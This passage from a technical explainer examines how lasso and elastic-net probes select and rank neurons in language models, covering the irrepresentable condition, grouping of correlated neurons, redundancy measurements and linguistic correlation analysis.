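Under a strong penalty, the lasso selects only A, the irrelevant neuron. As λ1 falls, A's weight grows until B and C enter at λ1 = 0.7, then shrinks, reaching zero only when λ1 does. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, attribute this kind of error to shrinkage. The penalty pulls the relevant weights too far towards zero, and the irrelevant input partly compensates.

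Zhao and Yu also give a general test, the irrepresentable condition. Call a neuron relevant if it has a non-zero weight in the true linear model of the label. Let R be the matrix of correlations among the relevant neurons, r_j the row of correlations between an irrelevant neuron j and the relevant ones, and s the list of signs (+1 or −1) of the relevant neurons' true weights. The condition is that, for every irrelevant neuron j,

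|r_j · R⁻¹ · s| < 1

To check the condition, we predict the irrelevant neuron from the relevant ones by linear regression, flip the sign of each coefficient whose neuron has a negative true weight, and add the coefficients. The condition requires this total to be between −1 and 1. In the example, B and C are uncorrelated, so their coefficients equal their correlations with the irrelevant neuron. The total is 1.2, which violates the condition.

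The signs of the true weights can determine whether the lasso selects an irrelevant input. If the label were B − C plus noise, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso could exclude A. Zhao and Yu ran a similar comparison on 1,000 simulated examples. They made an irrelevant input by adding two-thirds of each of two relevant inputs and some separate noise. When the relevant inputs had true weights of 2 and 3, the total was 4/3, and the lasso selected the irrelevant input first and never dropped it. When the weights were −2 and 3, the total was 0, and the lasso excluded the irrelevant input at a suitable penalty.

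Zhao and Yu prove two results for squared loss and a fixed number of inputs. If the condition holds with some margin and λ1 changes at a suitable rate as the number of examples grows, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the relevant inputs, with the right signs, approaches 1. If the condition fails, the probability does not approach 1 even with the best λ1 for each data set, chosen in hindsight, so more labelled text does not solve the problem.

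The condition always holds when only one neuron is relevant and no other neuron duplicates it exactly. It also holds when every correlation is smaller in absolute value than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant neurons. That limit is 0.33 for two relevant neurons and about 0.05 for ten. Larger correlations do not always break the condition, but it often failed in Zhao and Yu's simulations. With 256 inputs, it held for 19.5% of 1,000 random correlation matrices when 32 inputs were relevant, and for none when 64 were.

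The correlations between a language model's neurons aren't random, so these percentages don't apply to them directly. Still, a layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a property spread over dozens of them would probably violate the condition. Researchers can't check this directly, because the test requires knowing which neurons are relevant. One remedy that worked in Zhao and Yu's simulations is to select inputs with the lasso and then search for the best subset of them.

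### A neuron that only cancels noise

Even if the lasso selects exactly the relevant neurons, some of them may carry no information about the property on their own. In the noise-cancelling example from the first section, the best linear predictor subtracts the noise neuron from the signal-plus-noise neuron. The noise neuron is therefore relevant in Zhao and Yu's sense, and a lasso that selects exactly the relevant neurons will keep it.

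Adding a third neuron shows how badly a ranking by weight can go wrong. Suppose this neuron also contains the signal, mixed with different noise, and has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. The label is the signal itself, and the signal-plus-noise neuron contains the two in equal amounts. The optimality conditions give these weights:

| | Signal plus noise | The same noise alone | Signal plus other noise |
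|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight at λ1 = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Weight at λ1 = 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Weight at λ1 = 0.1 | 1.05 | −0.64 | 0.03 |
| Weight at λ1 = 0 | 1.41 | −1 | 0 |

At λ1 = 0.1, the noise neuron's weight is more than 20 times as large as the third neuron's, although only the third neuron predicts the label on its own. A strong penalty removes the noise neuron. But if the selected set includes all three neurons, an unpenalized refit gives the noise neuron a weight of −1 and the third neuron a weight of 0 (bottom row).

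If a selected neuron has a large weight but almost no correlation with the label, this suggests that the probe uses it to correct for other neurons. Such a neuron helps prediction, but listing it among the neurons that represent the property would be misleading.

### How correlated are neurons in language models?

The best-known measurement of correlation between neurons is by Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They studied BERT-base and XLNet-base, a transformer of similar size, and counted every hidden-state dimension as a neuron. Each model has 13 layers of 768 neurons, including the embedding layer, or 9,984 neurons in total. They recorded activations on about 44,000 tokens of the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, and computed the correlation between every pair of neurons, within and across layers.

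They then grouped the neurons by hierarchical clustering, using 1 − |correlation| as the distance. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, until no pair is closer than a threshold. They kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers for 11 language tasks on the kept neurons. With a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy.

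A distance of 0.7 is an absolute correlation of only 0.3, far below the 0.95 in the example above, so these figures don't mean that 85% of BERT's neurons have a near-duplicate. The accuracy test is also easy to pass. About 1,500 neurons remain, and Fan and colleagues' probe did well on just 100 random BERT neurons, so 1,500 random ones might also be enough.

A stricter threshold of 0.3, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.7, is more useful for studying near-duplicates. At that threshold, Dalvi and colleagues found that about 95% of clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or from neighbouring layers. One likely reason is that each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a dimension's value often changes little from one layer to the next. A probe trained on all layers together would then have more near-duplicates among its inputs than a probe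 trained on one layer, and the layer it selects for a property may be as arbitrary as the neuron.

Dalvi and colleagues also report that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any given task, but that figure counts irrelevant neurons as redundant, so it measures how few neurons a classifier needs rather than how many are alike. To build a practical classifier, they removed correlated neurons by clustering, then ranked the rest with an elastic-net probe. This leaves the probe fewer near-duplicates to choose between, but the neuron kept from each cluster is still chosen at random.

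In newer work on larger models, Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, measured correlations between feed-forward neurons on BoolQ yes/no questions. In the first, middle and last layers, they counted pairs within the same layer with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8. Llama-2-7B had 21,644 such pairs at full precision. With 11,008 neurons per layer, that is only about 0.01% of all pairs, but it averages 1.3 highly correlated partners per neuron. The partners may be concentrated in a few groups, in which case most neurons would have none.

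Phi-2, a smaller model, had 907,352 such pairs, more than 40 times as many. Some of these may be pairs of nearly silent neurons. In Phi-2's first layer, 21.5% of neurons never left the range from −0.1 to 0.1, compared with 0.05% in Llama-2-7B, and two neurons can be highly correlated even when their activations are small. Standardizing the activations would scale up these small values, so a probe would treat these neurons like any others. The pair counts differ so much that a redundancy figure for one model is a poor guide to another.

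Neurons with a shared function may be more correlated than average. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) examines feed-forward neurons that affect how Pythia and GPT-2 models predict rare words. It compares their effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a group's activations vary, with that of randomly chosen neurons. Effective dimensionality divided by the number of neurons was 0.72 to 0.81 for the rare-word neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for the random ones. The difference is modest, and most of the variation in both groups is independent. But it suggests that the average correlation across all neurons may understate the correlation among those that matter for one property.

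Neurons can also be redundant in their effect on the network's output, which correlations between activations do not measure. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested this by ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. They found six feed-forward neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts, they set nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero, then removed the six in every combination. They measured the change in next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.

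| Neurons kept from the group of six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the strongest neuron and one other | 0.65 |
| Only the strongest neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The "one other" in the third row is a neuron in layer 5. The strongest neuron recovers most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it alone changes almost nothing, because the other five make up for it. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

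This redundancy makes it harder to test an L1 probe's choice by removing the selected neuron and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If a probe kept one of the six "an" neurons and a researcher ablated only that one, the output would barely change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. A fairer test would also ablate the neurons that could replace it, including those the L1 penalty left out.

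## What does adding an L2 term change?

Adding an L2 term to an L1 probe, which gives the elastic net, makes the probe spread weight across strongly correlated neurons instead of giving it all to one. The probe then tends to keep or drop these neurons together, so it usually selects a larger set that depends less on small differences in the data. The elastic net doesn't guarantee that the selected neurons are the relevant ones, and in some cases it gives an irrelevant neuron more weight than the lasso does.

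### The two pairs again

The examples use the same loss and scaling as before. Let e be the list of errors, y − Xw. The slope of λ2·w² is 2λ2·w, which is zero when w is zero, so the threshold for a zero weight is still λ1. A neuron with a positive weight must satisfy

x_j·e = λ1 + 2λ2·w_j

The two identical neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with the label. With λ1 = 0.2 and λ2 = 0.25, their weights must be equal because both have the same inner product with the errors. The condition becomes 0.9 − 2w = 0.2 + 0.5w, so each neuron gets a weight of 0.28, whereas under the lasso, any split of a total weight of 0.7 was a solution.

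The near-duplicates had a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with the label. The lasso dropped neuron 2. Solving the two conditions at λ1 = 0.2 gives these weights as λ2 rises:

| λ2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lasso) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

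Neuron 2 enters the selected set once λ2 passes about 0.004. If a new sample of text swaps the two label correlations, the weights at λ2 = 0.25 become 0.24 and 0.31, but the probe still selects both neurons. Their order changes, so ranking neurons by weight and cutting the list between these two is still arbitrary.

The L2 term also makes selection less sensitive to sampling noise. In the earlier case of two equally good neurons and 1,000 examples, the lasso kept only one of the neurons in 64% of samples when their correlation was 0.99. With λ2 = 0.05, the same approximation gives a rate below 1% for every correlation in that table.

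### Why the weights even out

For a given total weight, the L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. The weights (0.7, 0) have a sum of squares of 0.49, while (0.35, 0.35) have 0.245. The L1 penalty is 0.7 for both. Zou and Hastie use this to prove that identical inputs get identical weights. Replacing two unequal weights with their average leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the penalty, so unequal weights can't be the minimum.

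When the neurons are only similar, an even split costs some accuracy, and the probe trades one against the other. If both weights are positive, subtracting one condition from the other gives

w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − r + 2λ2)

This is the lasso's formula with 2λ2 added to the denominator. At λ2 = 0.25 the denominator rises from 0.05 to 0.55, so the difference between the label correlations is multiplied by less than 2 instead of by 20.

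Any positive λ2 also makes the solution unique, even with exact duplicates, so in principle every solver should reach the same weights. In practice, a very small λ2 may have no visible effect. Suppose λ2 is 0.00001 and coordinate descent starts from zero on the identical pair. The first neuron gets almost all of the 0.7, and each later cycle moves only about 0.00001 from the first neuron to the second. A solver that stops when no weight changes by more than 0.0001 per cycle will stop almost at once and return nearly the same weights as the lasso.

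### The grouping theorem

Statisticians call this tendency of correlated inputs to get similar weights the grouping effect. Zou and Hastie give a bound on the difference. In the notation used here, if neurons i and j have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, then

|w_i − w_j| ≤ |y|·√(2(1 − ρ)) / (2λ2)

where |y| is the length of the label vector. (Their λ2 is twice this one, because their loss omits the factor of ½.)

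The proof takes three steps. Subtracting the two neurons' conditions cancels λ1 and leaves

2λ2·(w_i − w_j) = (x_i − x_j)·e

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and x_i − x_j has length √(2(1 − ρ)) because both columns have length 1. The length of e is at most the length of y, because setting every weight to zero makes the objective ½·|y|², and the minimum can't be higher than that.

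The theorem requires equal signs, but Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, shows that the same bound holds when the signs differ. The optimality conditions suggest why, since subtracting them when w_i is positive and w_j is negative leaves an extra 2λ1 that reduces the difference between the weights. The argument also works when one weight is zero, so the probe can drop a neuron and keep its near-duplicate only if the near-duplicate's weight is below the bound.

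The bound is very loose in the example. With ρ = 0.95, λ2 = 0.25 and |y| = 1, it is 0.63, but the two weights differ by only 0.07 and neither is above 0.32. Part of the gap comes from using the length of y instead of the length of the error vector e. Here e has length 0.57, which would lower the bound to 0.36. Zhou also tightens the estimate for models that fit the data well. The rest of the gap arises because e points in a quite different direction from x_i − x_j.

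Raising λ2 shrinks the bound, but it also shrinks the weights. By the same reasoning as in the proof, no weight can exceed |y|/(2λ2). The bound is therefore √(2(1 − ρ)) times this maximum, whatever λ2 is. That is 14% of the maximum at a correlation of 0.99, 32% at 0.95 and 100% at 0.5. So the theorem guarantees similar weights only for near-duplicates, and most pairs of neurons in a language model are far less correlated.

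### The bound for a logistic probe

Most probes use logistic loss rather than squared loss. Wang, Zhu and Zou (2006), in *The Doubly Regularized Support Vector Machine*, extend the theorem to any classification loss whose slope is bounded, and they name logistic regression as one case. They sum the loss over examples and scale the inputs to length 1. Converting their result to mean loss and standardized neurons gives

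|w_i − w_j| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / (2λ2)

The optimality conditions lead to the same bound. For a logistic probe, g_j is the mean of z_j·(y − p), and a neuron with a positive weight has g_j = λ1 + 2λ2·w_j. Subtracting the conditions for two neurons leaves

2λ2·(w_i − w_j) = mean over all examples of (z_i − z_j)·(y − p)

The error y − p is at most 1 in absolute value, so the right-hand side is at most the mean of |z_i − z_j|. That mean is at most the root-mean-square of z_i − z_j, which is √(2(1 − ρ)) for standardized neurons. (The printed proof by Wang and colleagues averages the two weights instead and seems to lose a factor of two, but their stated bound is right.) For a probe with several labels, the same bound holds for each label, since the errors are also at most 1 in absolute value.

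This bound is useless when λ2 is small. At λ2 = 0.01, it guarantees that two weights differ by less than 0.1 only if their neurons' correlation is above 0.999998. The bound can be multiplied by the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities, so a good fit tightens it somewhat. *Sparse Learning and Class Probability Estimation with Weighted Support Vector Machines* (2023) gives a version for probes that weight the two classes unequally, for instance because positive examples are rare.

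The elastic net can group correlated inputs strongly even where the theorem gives only a weak guarantee. Wang and colleagues simulated 30 examples in each of two classes, with 30 inputs per example. Only five inputs differed between the classes, and these had correlations of 0.8 with one another. They trained a support vector machine, another linear classifier, which uses the hinge loss. With an L1 penalty it failed to pick out the group, while with the elastic net it selected all five inputs and gave them similar weights.

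### The elastic net as a lasso with extra examples

Zou and Hastie show that an elastic net with squared loss is equivalent to a lasso on a larger dataset. The larger dataset has one artificial example for each neuron j, in which that neuron's activation is √(2λ2), every other activation is 0, and the label is 0. The squared-error loss on this example is ½·(√(2λ2)·w_j)² = λ2·w_j². These losses sum to the L2 term, so any lasso solver can fit the elastic net using the larger dataset.

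In the enlarged dataset, the columns for two neurons are less alike because each has an artificial example that the other lacks. Their correlation, measured by the angle between the columns, falls from r to r/(1 + 2λ2). At λ2 = 0.25, identical neurons have a correlation of 0.67 and the near-duplicates 0.63. One neuron is no longer a substitute for the other, so the lasso keeps both.

The lasso can select at most as many neurons as there are training examples. The extra examples also remove this limit, because the enlarged dataset has at least as many examples as neurons. For example, Zou and Hastie trained an elastic net on leukaemia data from 38 patients, and it kept 45 genes and classified all 34 test patients correctly.

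### The effect on k

With squared loss and uncorrelated neurons, the L2 term changes the weights but not the selection. The soft-thresholding formula becomes

w_j = sign(c_j)·max(|c_j| − λ1, 0) / (1 + 2λ2)

The L2 term shrinks every weight by the same factor and leaves the zero weights at zero. In the five-neuron example at λ1 = 0.2, adding λ2 = 0.25 changes the weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.2 and 0.07, and k is still 3. The L2 term doesn't change λmax for squared or logistic loss, because its slope is zero when all the weights are zero.

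When neurons are correlated, however, the L2 term lets more of them pass the threshold at a given λ1. It shrinks each selected neuron's weight, which leaves more of the error for its near-duplicates to explain. Holding k fixed then requires a larger λ1. For the pair with correlation 0.95, the lasso keeps only neuron 1 whenever λ1 is between 0.1 and 0.9. With λ2 = 0.25, λ1 has to be at least 0.79 to exclude neuron 2.

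Raising λ1 to hold k fixed also changes which neurons are selected. Suppose k = 5, and five identical neurons each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. Four other neurons, uncorrelated with these and with each other, each have a correlation of 0.4 with the label. The elastic net selects five neurons when λ1 is between 0.4 and 0.5, and all five are the identical copies. A lasso fitted by coordinate descent selects five when λ1 is below 0.4, and keeps one copy and the four other neurons. After an unpenalized refit, the elastic net's neurons explain 25% of the variance in the label and the lasso's explain 89%. The elastic net is better for finding every copy of a signal, but it can be much worse for predicting from few neurons.

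Near-duplicate neurons add little to prediction even with no limit on k. In the pair with correlation 0.95, neuron 1 alone explains 81.00% of the variance in the label, and adding the other neuron raises this to 81.03%.

Zou and Hastie also ran the elastic net in the four simulations described earlier, tuning each penalty for prediction on separate validation data. The table gives medians over 50 data sets. The "naive" column is the elastic net as described so far, before they correct its weights.

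| Relevant inputs | Kept by lasso | Kept by elastic net | Lasso error | Naive elastic net error | Corrected elastic net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 5 | 6 | 3.06 | 5.70 | 2.51 |
| 8 of 8 | 6 | 7 | 3.87 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| 20 of 40 | 24 | 27 | 65.0 | 41.0 | 56.6 |
| 15 of 40, in groups | 11 | 16 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 34.5 |

The elastic net kept more inputs than the lasso every time. With grouped inputs, this brought the number kept, k, close to the number that mattered. But when only three of eight inputs mattered, the elastic net kept six, at least three of which were irrelevant.

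An L2 term can also remove neurons. In the noise-cancelling example with three neurons, the lasso at λ1 = 0.1 gives the first neuron a weight of 1.05, the noise neuron −0.64 and the third neuron 0.03. Cancelling noise takes large weights of opposite sign, which the L2 term penalizes heavily because it squares them. Adding λ2 = 0.25 changes the weights to 0.43, −0.14 and 0.17, so the third neuron, which predicts the label on its own, ranks above the noise neuron, which only cancels noise. Once λ2 exceeds about 1.5, the noise neuron drops out.

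As λ2 grows without limit, all the weights approach zero and the errors approach the label itself. Whether a neuron is selected then depends only on its own correlation with the label, so k is the number of neurons whose correlation with the label exceeds λ1 in absolute value, including any that are redundant.

### The naive elastic net and its rescaling

Zou and Hastie call the solution that minimizes the elastic-net objective the naive elastic net, because it shrinks the weights twice, once through each penalty. The second shrinkage adds bias without reducing variance much. They correct for it by multiplying every weight by 1 + 2λ2, or 1 + λ2 in their notation. With uncorrelated neurons, this restores the lasso's weights exactly. In the near-duplicate example, it raises the weights from 0.31 and 0.24 to 0.47 and 0.36.

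The correction reduced the error in two of the four simulations and increased it in the other two, where at least half of the inputs were relevant and plain ridge regression did at least as well. The paper also tests both forms on prostate cancer data, predicting the level of an antigen in the blood from eight clinical measures. Cross-validation chose a very large L2 penalty for the corrected version (1,000 in the paper's notation), at which it sets each measure's coefficient separately. The corrected version had a test error of 0.381, against 0.499 for the lasso, though the test set had only 30 patients.

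Rescaling can make the total weight too large when neurons duplicate each other. Two identical neurons that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the label predict best when their weights total 0.9. At λ1 = 0.2, the rescaled total is 0.84 when λ2 is 0.25, but it passes 0.9 at λ2 = 0.4 and approaches 1.4 as λ2 grows. When λ2 is large, each neuron gets nearly the weight it would have by itself, so the prediction includes the same evidence twice.

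This correction doesn't affect which neurons are selected, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the zeros, the ranking, and each neuron's share of the total unchanged. A study that refits a probe on the selected neurons doesn't need the correction, because it discards the original weights.

### Groups that the probe does not identify

The elastic net can keep a group of correlated neurons together, but its weights don't show that the neurons form a group. At λ1 = 0.2 and λ2 = 0.25, two uncorrelated neurons with label correlations of 0.62 each get a weight of 0.28, the same as the two identical neurons. To find the groups, a researcher has to compute the correlations among the selected neurons or cluster them, as Dalvi and colleagues did before training their probe.

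The elastic-net penalty contains no information about which neurons are correlated. Lorbert, Eis and colleagues (2010), in *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic Net*, point out that it applies the same trade-off between sparsity and grouping to every pair. Their alternative uses a matrix of similarities to penalize similar pairs more like ridge and dissimilar pairs more like the lasso. Witten, Shojaie and Zhang (2013), in *The Cluster Elastic Net for High-Dimensional Regression With Unknown Variable Grouping*, object that the elastic net shrinks weights towards zero, when the aim is to bring correlated inputs' weights closer to each other. Their method estimates the groups along with the weights, but its objective isn't convex, so the algorithm finds only a local minimum.

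Shrinkage towards zero creates a particular problem for rankings by weight. If m identical neurons have a label correlation of c, the elastic net gives each of them

w = (c − λ1) / (m + 2λ2)

With c = 0.9 and the same penalties as before, a single neuron gets a weight of 0.47, each of two copies gets 0.28, and each of ten copies gets 0.07. A lone neuron with a label correlation of 0.35 would get 0.10 and rank above all ten. More copies of a signal lower the rank of each copy, so a cut-off can exclude the whole group. Keeping every neuron with a non-zero weight would retain all ten.

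### Recovering the right neurons

The elastic net has its own version of Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition, the test for whether a lasso can select exactly the relevant neurons. Zhu, Adjakossa and colleagues (2021), in *Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator*, write it out. In the notation used here, every irrelevant neuron j must satisfy

|r_j · (R + 2λ2·I)⁻¹ · (s + (2λ2/λ1)·w*)| < 1

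where r_j, R and s are the same correlations and signs as in the lasso's condition, I is the identity matrix, and w* lists the relevant neurons' true weights. Setting λ2 to zero gives the lasso's condition. According to Jia and Yu (2010), in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p ≫ n*, Yuan and Lin proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, the elastic net consistently selects the true model if and only if suitable penalties satisfy this condition. Jia and Yu extend the positive half of the result to growing numbers of inputs. The number of examples then has to grow faster than q·log(p − q), where q of the p inputs are relevant.

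The L2 term has two opposing effects on the condition. It enlarges the matrix being inverted, which lowers the total, but it also shrinks the relevant weights further, which leaves more error for irrelevant neurons to explain. Take the earlier example in which the label is B + C plus noise and the irrelevant neuron A has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The lasso's total is 1.2, already too high. The elastic net's total is

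1.2·(1 + 2λ2/λ1) / (1 + 2λ2)

B and C can enter the probe only if λ1 is below 1, and then this is always more than 1.2. At λ1 = 0.2, adding λ2 = 0.25 raises A's weight from 0.14 to 0.35 and lowers B's and C's from 0.71 to 0.39, so A looks almost as important as B and C, the neurons that determine the label.

The same algebra shows that adding an L2 term can't fix a failing lasso when the relevant neurons have equal positive true weights and equal correlations with each other. Zhu and colleagues simulated such data, with correlations of 0.3 among relevant inputs and 0.5 between relevant and irrelevant ones. Both conditions failed in every setting they tried. With penalties chosen using knowledge of the right answer, the elastic net still found all the relevant inputs, but it also selected more irrelevant ones than their own method, which first transforms the inputs to remove their correlations.

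Jia and Yu find cases where the elastic net can select the true model and the lasso cannot, but their examples indicate that when the lasso fails, the elastic net very likely fails too. The L2 term makes the estimates unique and more stable when inputs are highly correlated. But Bunea (2008), in *Honest variable selection in linear and logistic regression models*, similarly finds that it gives only a minor advantage for selecting the right variables in both types of model, and warns that too large a term may prevent selection. Zou and Zhang later proposed an adaptive elastic net that gives each input its own L1 penalty. They prove that, under weak regularity conditions, it has the oracle property, meaning that with enough data it performs as well as if the relevant inputs were known in advance.

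## How does linguistic correlation analysis rank neurons?

Linguistic correlation analysis trains one elastic-net probe on all of a network's neurons, sorts the neurons for each label by absolute weight, and merges the sorted lists into a single ranking. Dalvi and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for recurrent translation and language models. They released it in a toolkit, which *NeuroX* (2018) describes, and members of the group later applied it to BERT and other transformers. Because the ranking depends on the penalty strengths, the number of labels and the optimizer as well as on the network, some of the findings are hard to interpret.

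### Training the probe

Linguistic correlation analysis first runs the network over labelled text and records every neuron's activation at each word. In the translation model, the neurons are about 2,000 hidden-state dimensions of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Each word's activations and its tag form one training example for a softmax probe, which is logistic regression for several labels. The probe minimizes the elastic-net objective. The published formula sums the loss, but the software probably averages it, for reasons given below.

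The weights mean little if the probe predicts badly, so Dalvi and colleagues checked its accuracy first. The probe scored 93.5% when predicting English parts of speech from the translation model's activations. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without using the network, scores 91.6%, so a probe can get above 90% just by recognizing words. On French morphological tags, which mark features such as tense and number, the probe scored 88.0%, while the most-frequent-tag method scored 89.5%.

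The ranking uses the absolute value of each weight, because either a high or a low activation can indicate a label. For example, one neuron in the translation model has a strongly positive activation on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and a strongly negative one on past-tense forms such as "misappropriated", so it is useful for both labels.

### Merging the labels' lists

With several labels, each neuron has several weights, and the method has to combine them. It does this with weight mass, the sum of the absolute weights for one label. The procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, works as follows:

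1. Choose a small percentage p.
2. For each label, take the neurons with the largest absolute weights until they account for p% of that label's weight mass.
3. Pool the neurons from all labels, and add any new ones to the end of the ranking.
4. Raise p and repeat from step 2 until p reaches 100%.

Suppose a probe for nouns and verbs has four neurons with these weights:

| Neuron | Noun weight | Share of noun mass | Verb weight | Share of verb mass |
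|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | 0.05 | 5% |
| B | −3 | 30% | 0.1 | 10% |
| C | 1.5 | 15% | −0.25 | 25% |
| D | 0.5 | 5% | 0.6 | 60% |

At a small p, one neuron is enough for each label, A for nouns and D for verbs, so A and D enter the ranking together. Once p passes 50%, A no longer covers the required share of the noun mass, so B enters. Once p passes 60%, D no longer covers the required share of the verb mass, so C enters. The final ranking is A and D tied, then B, then C.

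Sorting the neurons by their largest absolute weight would give A, B, C, D, with the best verb neuron last. Using shares of mass prevents a label with large weights from filling the top of the ranking, so a neuron with a weight of 0.6 can rank above one with a weight of −3.

The step size determines how many neurons tie. If p rises in steps of 25 points, B and C both enter at 75%. NeuroX raises p by one point at a time by default, and the order within each step is arbitrary. Even a one-point step can add many neurons in a real network. If a probe on 9,984 neurons spread its weight evenly, 1% of one label's mass would take 100 neurons, and the first step could add well over a thousand for a few dozen labels. A strong L1 penalty concentrates the weight, so fewer neurons enter at each step, but every label still contributes at least one neuron to the first step.

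Dalvi and colleagues also used weight mass to measure how widely the network spreads each property, by counting the neurons needed to make up 25% of a label's mass. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen neurons, while the end-of-sentence mark needed fewer than ten and the names of months a couple. They concluded that the network spreads open classes of words, which keep gaining members, across many neurons and closed classes across few.

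Label frequency could explain part of this pattern, because months are rarer than nouns and the same λ1 tends to leave rare labels with fewer neurons, as shown earlier. But frequency can't explain all of it, because later work with the same method also selected only about ten neurons for determiners such as "the", which are very common.

### The penalty grid

Dalvi and colleagues trained probes for English parts of speech at nine values of each penalty strength, then chose the strengths by hand. The table shows part of their grid, with accuracy in percent.

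| λ1 | λ2 = 0 | λ2 = 10⁻⁵ | λ2 = 10⁻³ | λ2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 93.71 | 80.51 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 93.41 | 93.40 | 93.09 | 80.31 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90.87 | 90.87 | 90.66 | 78.81 |
| 10⁻³ | 82.80 | 82.80 | 82.71 | 67.00 |
| 10⁻² | 47.73 | 47.73 | 47.68 | 23.51 |
| 0.1 | 14.30 | 14.30 | 14.30 | 14.30 |

At 14.30% accuracy, the probe's weights have presumably all gone to zero, so it gives every word the most common tag. They wanted a penalty that would select neurons without losing much accuracy, and used 10⁻⁵ for both λ1 and λ2 in every experiment. This lowers accuracy by 0.61 points, nearly all of it because of the L1 term.

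The grid can show which penalties are too strong, but not which of the weaker ones gives the best ranking, since accuracy is highest with no penalty. The grid also can't show whether the L2 term makes correlated neurons share weight, because near-duplicate neurons give almost the same predictions however the probe divides the weight between them.

### Masking and retraining

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom tenth of the neurons and measured the probe's accuracy in two ways. In masking, they set all other activations to zero and reused the trained probe. In retraining, they fitted a new probe to the neurons they had kept. These are the results for English parts of speech:

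| Accuracy (%) | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| Top tenth, masking | 69.8 | 54.2 |
| Bottom tenth, masking | 15.8 | 18.4 |
| Top tenth, retraining | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| Bottom tenth, retraining | 80.6 | 62.4 |

The probe's low accuracy when only the bottom tenth of neurons is kept follows almost directly from how the method ranks neurons. These neurons have the smallest weights, so masking the others leaves scores that barely vary from word to word. The probe then gives nearly every word the same tag, and its accuracy of 15.8% is close to the 14.30% of a probe with no weights. Masking confirms that the probe relies on the neurons with large weights, but it doesn't test whether the other neurons contain information.

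Retraining the probe on only the lowest-ranked tenth of the translation model's neurons recovers most of the lost accuracy. One reason is that an informative neuron can get a small weight when other neurons carry the same information. A new probe trained without those neurons can give it a large weight.

Another reason is the new probe's capacity. A tenth of the translation model is about 200 neurons, so with dozens of tags the probe has thousands of weights to fit. The probe can use these weights to recognize common words, and giving each word its usual tag is enough for 91.6% accuracy. The bottom neurons therefore need only carry traces of the current word, and hundreds of neurons together might do that even if none of them represents grammar.

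The language model's bottom neurons recover less than the translation model's. Averaged over all tasks, the gap between the top and bottom tenths after retraining was 25.5 points in the language models and 12.8 in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information more widely, but caution that the architectures differ, since only the translation encoder processes each sentence in both directions. Size may also matter. At their settings, a two-layer network that processes sentences in one direction would have about 1,000 neurons, so its bottom tenth would be about 100, half as many as in the translation model.

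### An automatic search for the penalties

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* extended the method in 2020 to BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo, an earlier language model. It replaced the choice by hand with a score for each pair of penalties:

S(λ1, λ2) = α·(A_t − A_b) − β·(A_z − A_l)

Here A_t is the probe's accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons unmasked, and A_b is its accuracy with only the bottom 20% unmasked. A_l is its accuracy with all neurons, and A_z is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties. The first term is larger when the top neurons give much higher accuracy than the bottom ones, and the second subtracts the accuracy lost to the penalties.

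Both α and β were 0.5, and A_z is the same for every pair of penalties, so the search picks the pair with the largest A_t − A_b + A_l. A pair that loses one point of accuracy (A_l) therefore still scores higher if it gains more than one point of separation (A_t − A_b). This favours strong penalties. When most of the weight is in a few neurons, masking the other 80% reduces accuracy only slightly, so A_t is high. For parts of speech in BERT, the chosen probe scored 90.16% on the test set with the top neurons and 16.86% with the bottom ones.

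The search selected λ1 = 10⁻³ and λ2 = 10⁻² for that task, which are 100 and 1,000 times the values from 2018. In the earlier grid, a λ1 of 10⁻³ lowered accuracy from 94% to 83%, but BERT's probe reached 96.04% with the same λ1. The scale of the activations may explain the difference. An LSTM, the type of recurrent network used in the 2018 work, has activations between −1 and 1. BERT's hidden state has no such limit, and larger activations need smaller weights, which the same λ1 penalizes less.

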